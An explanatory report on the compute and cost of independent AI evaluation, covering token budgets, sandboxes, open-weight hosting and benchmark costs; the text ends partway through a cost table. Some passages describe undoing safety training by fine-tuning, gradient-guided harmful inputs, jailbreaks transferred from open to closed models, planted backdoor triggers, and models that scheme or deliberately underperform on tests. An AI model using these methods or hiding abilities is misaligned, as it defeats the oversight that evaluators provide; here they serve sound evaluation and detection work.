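# Shared Computing Platforms for Independent AI Evaluation

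## Who are the independent evaluators, and what is compute?

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI models by people who did not build them and are not controlled by the developer, the company or laboratory that did. Universities, nonprofits, government institutes and a few firms do this work. Regulators, buyers and journalists rely on the results because the usual alternative is the developer's own account of its product. Testing requires compute, the processing power used to train, run or study a model, which comes mainly from AI chips called GPUs. Around 2019, a graduate student could test a leading language model on one machine. Today's strongest models run only on large groups of chips, and tests have grown from single questions to tasks that can take a model hours.

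### Tasks, runs and scores

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and a few examine a company's safety procedures instead of the model.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can repair software. The task is a short program with one fault, plus a set of automatic checks that a repaired program would pass. The model works as an agent, which means it takes many steps with tools, opening files, editing them and trying out the program. It does this inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where mistakes do no harm. When the agent stops, the checks run, and the score is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Each attempt is called a run. A model's output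 varies between runs, so the researcher repeats the task ten times and finds, say, seven successes. The software that gives the model its tasks, records what happens and scores the results is called the harness.

The researcher can learn little about software repair in general from one faulty program. If she collects 200 of them and keeps both the collection and the scoring rule unchanged, she has a benchmark that other people can use on other models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) similarly defines an evaluation as any systematic assessment of how a model behaves in context, and a benchmark as the standardised material that makes such assessments comparable across models and over time.

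A metric is the quantity that someone computes from the scores, and the choice of metric can change how models compare. For example, two models might each make ten attempts to repair each of two faulty programs. Model A repairs the first program every time and the second never. Model B repairs each program five times. Both have an average success rate of 50%. If the metric counts only the programs that a model repairs in all ten attempts, A gets one out of two and B gets none. A firm that wants dependable help with routine repairs should prefer A. Someone worried about what a model could do at its best should look more closely at B, which repaired both programs at least once.

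One widely cited metric comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit. It measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, in terms of the time a person would need. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's research found this length doubled about every seven months over a six-year period.

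An evaluation standard is an agreed, written way to run, score or report tests. Several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside testing and includes questions about conflicts of interest. METR staff helped to write it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release. It got four, and it reduced the scope of the assessment. AEF-1 describes 20 business days or more as often necessary. Readers know about the shorter testing period and reduced scope, which the scores alone would not show, because SecureBio followed the standard and disclosed them.

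### Chips, tokens and clusters

Developers use compute for training and inference. During training, chips process enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Evaluation is mostly inference, although evaluators sometimes train a model a little further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. This is part of what the field calls elicitation.

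Inference is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. Developers charge for both the tokens that go into the model and those that come out. Agents use tokens quickly because the model processes the accumulated record of its work again at each step. If the software-repair agent takes 50 steps and the record averages 20,000 tokens, one run uses a million input tokens. Running the agent ten times on each of 200 programs makes 2,000 runs, and this full set of runs, called a sweep, uses two billion input tokens. These figures are invented but not unusual. Chip use is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour, so eight chips working for three hours use 24 GPU-hours.

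The unit an evaluator pays in depends on the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters, and outsiders use the model over the internet through the developer's interface, or API. The model runs on chips belonging to the developer or a cloud company, so the evaluator needs no GPU and either pays by the token or gets credits, which are free or discounted use for a limited time. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but the evaluator then has to find chips to run it on. This gives the evaluator white-box access, the ability to examine the model's parameters and internal activity, whereas API access normally shows only inputs and outputs.

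Running a large open-weight model is where ordinary machines give out. The biggest have around a trillion parameters or more. At one byte per parameter that makes a terabyte, which is more than any single AI chip holds in its memory. The evaluator has to split the model across several chips, and those chips must exchange intermediate results for every token they produce, so slow connections leave expensive hardware idle. High-performance computing, in the sense that matters here, adds to a single machine the following:

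- many chips with fast links between them, inside each machine and from one machine to the next;
- fast shared storage, since a terabyte takes about 17 minutes to load at one gigabyte per second and 20 seconds at fifty;
- a scheduler, the software that queues jobs, assigns chips to them and holds each user to an allocation.

A group of machines with all of this is a cluster. Much evaluation work doesn't need the fast links. The 2,000 repair runs do not depend on one another, so if the model fits on one chip, they can run on any available machines, however scattered. The links help in training and when the model is too big for one machine. The scheduler becomes necessary once several groups share the same chips, whatever they run.

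### Who does the testing

Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide specialise in evaluation. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups outside these organisations also evaluate models. Reuel and colleagues collected 248 sources that reported on models after their release, and 211 were entirely the work of third parties, meaning people other than the model's developer. These third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups of people more broadly and rigorously than developers did. The study excluded joint assessments like those METR does with developers, which deal with other risks, so it describes academic and community evaluators better than specialist organisations.

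Nonprofits are the best-known specialists. METR tests the most advanced agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens they provide. Transluce, which builds AI systems for examining other AI systems, is also funded by philanthropy. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that it receives grants and also does paid work for developers, including OpenAI, which commissioned FrontierMath.

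Apollo Research, still often listed as a nonprofit, studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it left the nonprofit that had housed it, became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit), and raised its first round of money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the move because demand was growing and it expected to have trouble meeting that demand at scale as a nonprofit. It now also sells monitoring tools for AI agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that evaluations had dropped to second place in the company's scheming research, behind work on how scheming arises, though campaigns of tests on developers' models remained central to the agenda.

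Other testers were commercial from the start. Vals AI builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Larger firms started evaluating AI more recently. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with Anthropic paying for their work.

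Several governments have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, where developers let them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI also develops technical standards, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. The European Union's AI Office depends more on outsiders. It has a technical assistance contract with METR, and Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, argues that the office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards and that private nonprofits have stepped in to help.

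University groups and volunteer research communities overlap heavily. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a nonprofit. The EvalEval Coalition, under which Reuel and colleagues did their study, brings together researchers from Stanford, ETH Zurich, Edinburgh and many other universities with staff of EleutherAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Three of the study's authors list no institution, and people in that position have no employer's cluster to use.

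### How small the field is

Amended filings for Anthropic's planned share offering allow a comparison between evaluators and a developer they test. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's spending, and *Anthropic revised S-1* (Financial Express, 2026) reports its headcount. The table also includes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote independent safety audits. AVERI's figures come from Fortune (2026).

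| Organisation | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | fewer than 50 full-time | about $71 million in commitments over six months to August 2026 | CNBC, METR |
| Vals AI | about 30, up from 8 within the year | $40 million funding round, August 2026 | CNBC |
| AVERI | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026, towards $13 million for two years | Fortune |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | $17.5 billion in operating expenses, July to September 2026 | Financial Express, Nolan |

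At that quarter's rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of METR's $71 million in about nine hours, or about ten if we exclude $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The gap is wider for compute alone. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of nearly $19 billion. Epoch AI lists a July 2026 grant of $600,000 specifically for compute, and Anthropic spent that much about every 13 minutes on average over the nine months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers, and Epoch AI can presumably also use the $22.7 million in general support that the same funder gave it in October.

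Evaluators have far more money than they did two years ago. METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's report on its tax filing, and the commitments it announced in August 2026 are more than five times as large. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Late in 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, and it has raised far more than that. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that does safety research and evaluations, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

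Money may no longer be METR's tightest constraint. Business Standard reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider the shortage was of talent, and that METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Money may still be the main constraint for smaller groups. Apart Research is using a $200,000 grant from Founders Pledge to run a six-month series of tests for manipulation by AI models. Transluce, in an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, listed a tenfold increase in its compute budget among its first uses for new money.

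A shortage of compute probably hurts small nonprofits, university groups and people without an institution most, and a shared platform would mainly be for them. How much it would help depends on what evaluators use large amounts of compute for and which tests they now shrink or skip because of the cost. It also depends on what the platform would have to supply besides chips, since a cluster is of little use to an evaluator who cannot access the model.

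## What do evaluators need large amounts of compute for?

Evaluators use compute in eight main ways. Some require only a developer's API, so the evaluator needs no AI chips, while others require a cluster. Sandboxes need many computers, but mostly ordinary ones.

| Use | Main hardware | Is API access enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent runs | GPUs that run the model | Yes |
| Sandboxes | Ordinary processors and memory | No, the API supplies only the model |
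| Automated judges | GPUs that run the judge | Yes |
| Hosting an open-weight model | One to several 8-chip servers | Only for tests that look at outputs alone |
| Fine-tuning for elicitation | From one chip to well over a hundred | Partly, where the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Study of internal activity | Enough chips to hold the model, plus storage | Rarely |
| Training models with planted flaws | One or two chips per small model, many models | Partly |
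| Tasks in which the agent trains models | GPUs inside the sandbox | No |

### Long agent runs and token budgets

An agent that repairs one small program might use a million tokens, and longer work takes far more. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI compared how long a skilled person would take on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Tasks that would take a person longer generally needed more tokens, though with a lot of scatter. Roughly, a task that takes a person an hour takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions.

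To keep costs down, evaluators set a token budget, which caps the tokens an agent may use in one run. The longest tasks are the most likely to exhaust it, and the run then counts as a failure even if the agent would have succeeded with more tokens. In tests for dangerous abilities, this makes the model look safer than it is, because a criminal group or hostile state that wants a working cyberattack has no reason to stop at the evaluator's budget.

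In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI measured how much of a model's ability an evaluation misses when its token budget is small. They tested six models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath, HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Every model used the same simple scaffold, the software that connects an agent to its tools. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that it could keep working beyond the amount of text it can process at once.

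The agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. After each answer, it learned whether the answer was right in half of the runs and got only an acknowledgement in the other half. The design called for five runs per task in each condition, or 23,880 runs in total. If every run had used its full budget, the total would have been about 330 billion tokens, but most runs ended earlier.

For each run, the researchers recorded whether the agent succeeded and, if so, how many tokens it had used by that point. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is the share of all runs that had succeeded by token *t*. One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget, so the scores form a curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

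The benefit of extra tokens depended heavily on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, allowing ten million tokens instead of the usual one million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing five million instead of 64,000 raised it by 11.9 points. Both gains varied widely between models. On the remaining benchmarks, exceeding the usual limits added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. AISI's summary reports a far larger gain on software tasks, about 25%, because it measures from one million tokens. Published tests on the two software benchmarks already allow up to about 7 and 16 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes before those limits.

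The effect was clearest in hacking tasks. The study included AISI's earlier data on 71 tasks in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string. All ten models tested on these were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a similar earlier finding by AISI and the security firm Irregular. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

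These differences affect the estimates that governments read. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

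These gains may not fully apply outside the tests, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Accepting any right answer seems fair for hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again. It makes less sense for medical advice, where nobody tells the patient which of several answers was correct.

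A larger budget does not always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose with spending, but that more expensive runs on a defensive security benchmark did not necessarily do better. A token limit can also distort comparisons between models. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed and another on 19%, so the limit probably affected the first model's score more.

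AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track trends in hacking ability. It says that without the cap, success rates on its tasks are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. An evaluator with a bigger token budget therefore also needs longer tasks, which people have to write.

API access is enough for all of this, provided that the developer sets the limit on tokens per minute high enough to run hundreds of agents at once. Some work can also be split into shorter runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a success if at least one succeeded, the success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Mathematics, hacking and software tasks mostly need one long, uninterrupted run.

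### Sandboxes

An evaluator who tests an agent through an API still has to provide a sandbox for the agent to work in. The model only returns text, such as a command to run a program, and the harness runs that command in the sandbox. For software repair, a sandbox is a small virtual computer with a few processor cores and some memory. If an evaluator runs 200 agents at once and gives each sandbox two cores and 8 GB of memory, the sandboxes need 400 cores and 1.6 TB of memory in total. Four large ordinary servers can supply this without GPUs.

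Sandboxes usually run out of memory before processing power, because a sandbox is idle while the model produces its next step but still has to hold its files and running programs. In the AISI study, a single model response could take up to 90 minutes, so a sandbox may have to stay up for many hours during a long run with many responses. If it crashes near the end, the evaluator has paid for the tokens but has no valid result. Hacking tests need even more machines, because the target is often a whole simulated network, and they must be strictly isolated from the internet.

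Faulty sandboxes can distort scores. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes an analysis by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs agents on many benchmarks under the same conditions. The analysis found environment errors in about 40% of runs on two of the project's benchmarks. Slow sandboxes can also distort scores when a benchmark limits time instead of tokens. TerminalBench allows up to 3.3 hours for some tasks, and an agent on an overloaded server completes fewer steps in that time than it would on an idle one.

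### Automated judges

Automatic checks can test whether a repaired program works, but they cannot grade an essay or a medical conversation, so evaluators usually have another model, called an automated judge, do the grading. Judging requires only inference, so API access is enough, but it can greatly increase the amount of inference an evaluation needs. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce 20 research papers, has 8,316 separate grading criteria. Replacing a small judge with a more capable one multiplied the cost of grading a paper by more than twelve.

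In the AISI study, the judge for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that graded both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The researchers checked that unreliable grading did not explain the gains from extra runs on those benchmarks. A judge also stopped a run when it found three answers in a row with the same meaning. In the runs without feedback, this rule ended about two thirds of the runs on TerminalBench and more than 90% on each of the other four benchmarks. If the judge wrongly treated different answers as equivalent, it cut runs short, and the flat curve would look like the limit of the model's ability. The researchers list this among the study's limitations.

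Evaluators can check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework for this from July 2025. The check is easier to repeat with an open-weight judge, because nobody else can change or withdraw the evaluator's own copy. Hosting one takes GPUs, although a small judge may fit on a single GPU.

### Hosting an open-weight model

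Open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones that evaluators can learn a good deal from them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match the leading closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Cloud companies offer many open-weight models through APIs, which are enough for testing a model's outputs. Evaluators host a model themselves to keep the exact version fixed, to keep test questions secret from other companies, or to work with the parameters directly.

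Running a model requires at least enough memory to hold its parameters, which is 1,000 GB for a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone require 13 chips. Data centres normally buy these chips in servers of eight, so the evaluator needs two servers. Their 16 chips hold 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for everything else, mainly the working memory that the model keeps for each conversation in progress.

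That calculation applies to current models. Mistral Large 4, released by the French company Mistral in October 2026, has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). For an older model of about the same size, the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* recommends at least 16 chips to run it at one byte per parameter, even with H200 chips, which have 141 GB of memory each. Eight H200s could hold the parameters but would have little memory left for long conversations.

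Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The size of the model file varies greatly with how compactly it stores each parameter.

| Kimi, 2.8 trillion parameters | Size | 80 GB chips for the parameters alone | 8-chip servers |
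|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes each | 5.6 TB | 70 | 9 |
| One byte each | 2.8 TB | 35 | 5 |
| Half a byte each | 1.4 TB | 18 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 as released, about 0.56 bytes each | 1.56 TB | 20 | 3 |

The last row is for Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot AI trained further to make K3.1 Pro. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded its files, which took up 1,560.94 GB, and ran the model on four servers with 32 chips of 80 GB in total, one server more than the parameters require. Another user ran it on two servers of H200 chips, and *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports 102.75 GB of parameters on each chip. One server is enough with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 GB each.

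Only a small part of such a model is used for each token. Kimi K3 consists of 896 blocks called experts, and 16 of them are active per token, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) from the project behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models. This design makes the model much faster because it computes with only about 104 billion parameters at a time. It doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because all the experts have to be ready in case the next token needs different ones.

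### Fine-tuning and internal activity

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may still be able to fulfil them. An evaluator can test for this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on a small set of relevant examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The result shows what people could do with an open-weight model after downloading it, or with a closed model if they stole its parameters or the developer let customers fine-tune it.

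Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running the model. A common method stores each parameter and its gradient (a number that shows which way to adjust the parameter) at two bytes each, plus two running averages at four bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 84 GB, slightly more than one 80 GB chip holds. A model with a trillion parameters needs 12 TB, or 150 chips, which need fast links because they exchange data constantly. Other methods save memory by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. These methods need closer to the amount of memory used to run the model, so an evaluator with a few servers can fine-tune large open-weight models.

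Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, so evaluators don't need chips of their own. But the developer can screen the training examples, and a filter that blocks harmful ones also prevents evaluators from running tests that depend on them.

In a white-box study, evaluators record a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces for each token. If a model has 60 layers and each list holds 8,000 two-byte numbers, one token yields nearly 1 MB of activations, and a million tokens yield almost 1 TB. The evaluator needs enough chips to hold the model and fast storage for the results. An evaluator who also has gradients can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying inputs one after another.

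Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If she has only the outputs, she can collect examples and look for a pattern, but with the activations she can train a simple classifier to tell from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be reacting to the difference. This is not conclusive, because the activations might contain the information in a form that the classifier cannot detect.

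Ordinary API access does not allow this kind of work. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let auditors run their own analyses on the developers' servers without copying the parameters, which they call de facto white-box access. The developer would then supply the compute. Alternatively, auditors could work in the developer's offices.

### How much can black-box tests settle?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter and will probably miss rare failures, especially hidden triggers that someone has planted in the model. They also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a safe answer may come from a filter that a later version drops. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers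 to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. The model's own explanation of an answer is often a poor guide to how it reached the answer.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, and that understanding the model's internals could also provide evidence that one doesn't. That evidence would depend on interpretability, the study of what a model's internal activity means, which they acknowledge remains imperfect. They also acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is an open problem. Their case for fine-tuning and gradient-based attacks is stronger, since those methods already find failures that prompting misses.

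Evaluators can also use compute to develop attacks on closed models whose internals they can't access. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models, and the same text then worked on the closed ones. An evaluator with GPUs and an open-weight model can therefore develop an attack locally and test it through the closed model's API.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests are inexpensive to repeat, work the same way whatever the model's design, and show how the system behaves in use. They also carry less risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, so the two papers differ mostly in emphasis. The later one leaves open which audits need more access.

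Work from 2026 is closer to the position of Casper and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) repeats the point about the number of possible inputs and adds that black-box results depend on the evaluator's skill at elicitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access is still often limited to black-box APIs, at the developer's discretion, and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch. Definitions of the access levels still differ. *Expanding External Access* counts unfiltered fine-tuning as grey-box access, a middle level that gives a partial view of the model's internals, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box and de facto white-box access. Because of this disagreement, listing the techniques used tells readers more than naming only the access level.

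In its work on token budgets, AISI got its gains from queries alone, by using more tokens and more attempts. So part of the apparent weakness of black-box testing is a shortage of compute, which evaluators could fix without asking developers for anything except higher limits.

Black-box tests are a good way to find out whether a model can do something. If an agent produces a working attack in a sandbox, the evaluator does not need to see the parameters to know that it can. These tests are also good for measuring how a product treats ordinary users with all its filters on, or whether it serves speakers of one language worse than another. They are poor at showing that a model lacks a behavior, because no number of clean answers shows that it has no hidden trigger or isn't deliberately underperforming on a test.

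### Models with planted flaws

When a test finds no flaws in a model, evaluators want to know how often it would have caught a flaw that was there. One way to estimate this is to train models with known flaws. The evaluator copies a small open-weight model and trains a chosen flaw into each copy. One might give wrong answers about chemistry whenever the question looks like part of an exam, and another might write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. The evaluator also trains some copies on harmless material to serve as clean models. Colleagues who don't know which copies are flawed then run the test. If they flag 16 of 20 flawed models and 3 of 20 clean ones, the test has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 15% for flaws of this sort.

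Training one model takes little compute, but the full set takes much more. A copy with 7 billion parameters needs one or two chips, depending on the method. At 20 GPU-hours each, the 40 models take 800 GPU-hours, and then the test has to run on all of them. These numbers are only an example, but the work suits a shared cluster because the jobs are independent and need no fast links between machines, and a scheduler can fit them into gaps between larger jobs. Once somebody has trained such a set, other evaluators can use it to check their own tests.

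Evaluators could make some models with planted flaws through a developer's fine-tuning API, but the API may reject the training data and would not let them check a white-box method. The main doubt about using planted flaws is how well the results carry over to real cases. A flaw trained in over a few hours may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident during months of training, and a small model may have simpler internals than the models people worry about. A test that misses planted flaws is probably a poor one, but a test that catches them might still miss accidental flaws.

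### Agents that train models

Some evaluations test whether an agent can do AI research. Evaluators care about this partly because models that speed up the development of other models could leave less time to check the new ones. The agent writes and runs training code during these tests, so its sandbox needs GPUs even when evaluators access the agent through an API.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists the compute requirements of several benchmarks. METR's RE-Bench has seven research tasks, each allowing up to 8 hours on one to six H100 chips, so one attempt at the whole set takes 56 to 336 GPU-hours. OpenAI's MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on one smaller chip for each of 75 data science competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours in total. ResearchGym takes about 360 GPU-hours for three attempts at each of five tasks. PaperBench takes 12 hours for each of its 20 papers, or 240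 GPU-hours. These benchmarks limit agents by time, so an agent that uses fewer tokens doesn't necessarily use fewer GPU-hours.

These tests are also hard to shrink, because shortening the training time changes what the agent can achieve and therefore what the benchmark measures. Because many groups could not afford to run the full PaperBench, OpenAI made a cheaper version in which the agent writes the code for a paper but nobody runs it. Its judge can check that the code looks right, but checking whether it reproduces the paper's results still requires GPUs to run it.

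## What does an evaluation cost?

An evaluator pays for the tokens the model uses, for time on any chips the test itself needs, for scoring, and for people's work:

cost = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + (GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour) + judging + human work

The software-repair agent in the earlier example attempts each of 200 faulty programs ten times, and every run sends the model a million input tokens over 50 steps. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the model also writes 20,000 output tokens per run, each run would cost $8.00 for input and $0.80 for output, and all 2,000 runs would cost $17,600.

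Caching would make the real bill much smaller. Most of the input at each step is text that the model processed in the previous step, and developers charge less for reusing it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the cached price is $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. If the record of a run grows steadily to 40,000 tokens, only 40,000 of the million input tokens are new. The input then costs about $0.70 per run, and the sweep costs about $3,000. An estimate that ignores caching can be several times too high. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports 1,755 runs that used 8.13 billion tokens but cost only as much as 1.38 billion would at full price.

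PaperBench, in which agents reproduce 20 research papers, has costs for nearly every term in the formula. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the tokens for one attempt with OpenAI's older model o1 at about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. The 20 attempts also take 240 GPU-hours, which cost $360 at $1.50 an hour, and an automated judge costs $66 per paper, or $1,320. The total is about $9,700. With o1 as the judge instead of the smaller o3-mini, grading would cost $16,600, about twice as much as the agent's tokens.

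### Published prices

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. Costs varied widely. One pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on live websites, cost more than $450. On GAIA, whose questions require web searches and reasoning, the cheapest agent cost 5 cents per question and the most expensive about $10. Some of HAL's figures for software tasks are too high because one scaffold used caching but the team recorded the full price.

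The table compares GAIA with five other evaluations. The GAIA range comes from Kapoor and colleagues. The other figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which assumes that an H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour and the smaller A10 costs $1.50.

| Evaluation | What the money buys | Main compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | One language model's answers in 42 test scenarios | API use, or 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for open models | $85 to $10,926 in API fees |
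| GAIA | One agent's answers to 165 questions | API use | $8 to $1,686 |
| RE-Bench | One attempt at each of 7 AI research tasks | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840, plus the agent's tokens |
| The Well | A test of one new neural network design on 16 sets of physics simulations | 960 H100-hours | $2,400 |
| MLE-bench | One attempt at each of 75 data science competitions | 1,800 A10-hours and API use | $5,500 |
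| PaperBench | One attempt to reproduce each of 20 papers | 240 A10-hours and API use | $9,700 |

The upper end for GAIA may be out of date. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* mentions a $2,829 run that HAL's paper does not list.

A later analysis of HELM, Stanford's test of language models on fixed questions, found that evaluators could cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because a few questions account for most of the differences between models. The savings are much smaller for agent benchmarks, where the best method so far keeps only tasks of medium difficulty and saves a factor of 2 to 3.5.

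The cost of an evaluation on The Well can hardly fall. Training one network takes 12 hours on one chip, but the protocol trains it with five different settings on each of 16 datasets, so testing a design takes 80 times as much compute as training it once. Cheaper tokens don't lower that cost, and they lower only part of the cost of MLE-bench, where chip time accounts for about $2,700. If GPT-6.2 Astra used as many tokens as the older model behind the estimate, those tokens would cost about $1,600 at full price instead of $2,800, but the chip time would cost the same.

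HAL has stopped adding new models while its team studies reliability, so cost figures for evaluating the newest models have to come from elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. It calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites the company's figures for Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The model wrote 275 million tokens across all the tasks, and at $40 per million, this output alone cost $11,000.

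Other tests have lower cost figures. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports index costs from September 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives costs for AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists the median cost of tasks that people gave to agents.

| Model | Test | Cost per task | Source |
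|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Intelligence Index, November 2026 | $26.54 | O’Shei |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index, September 2026 | $7.63 | TRT Haber |
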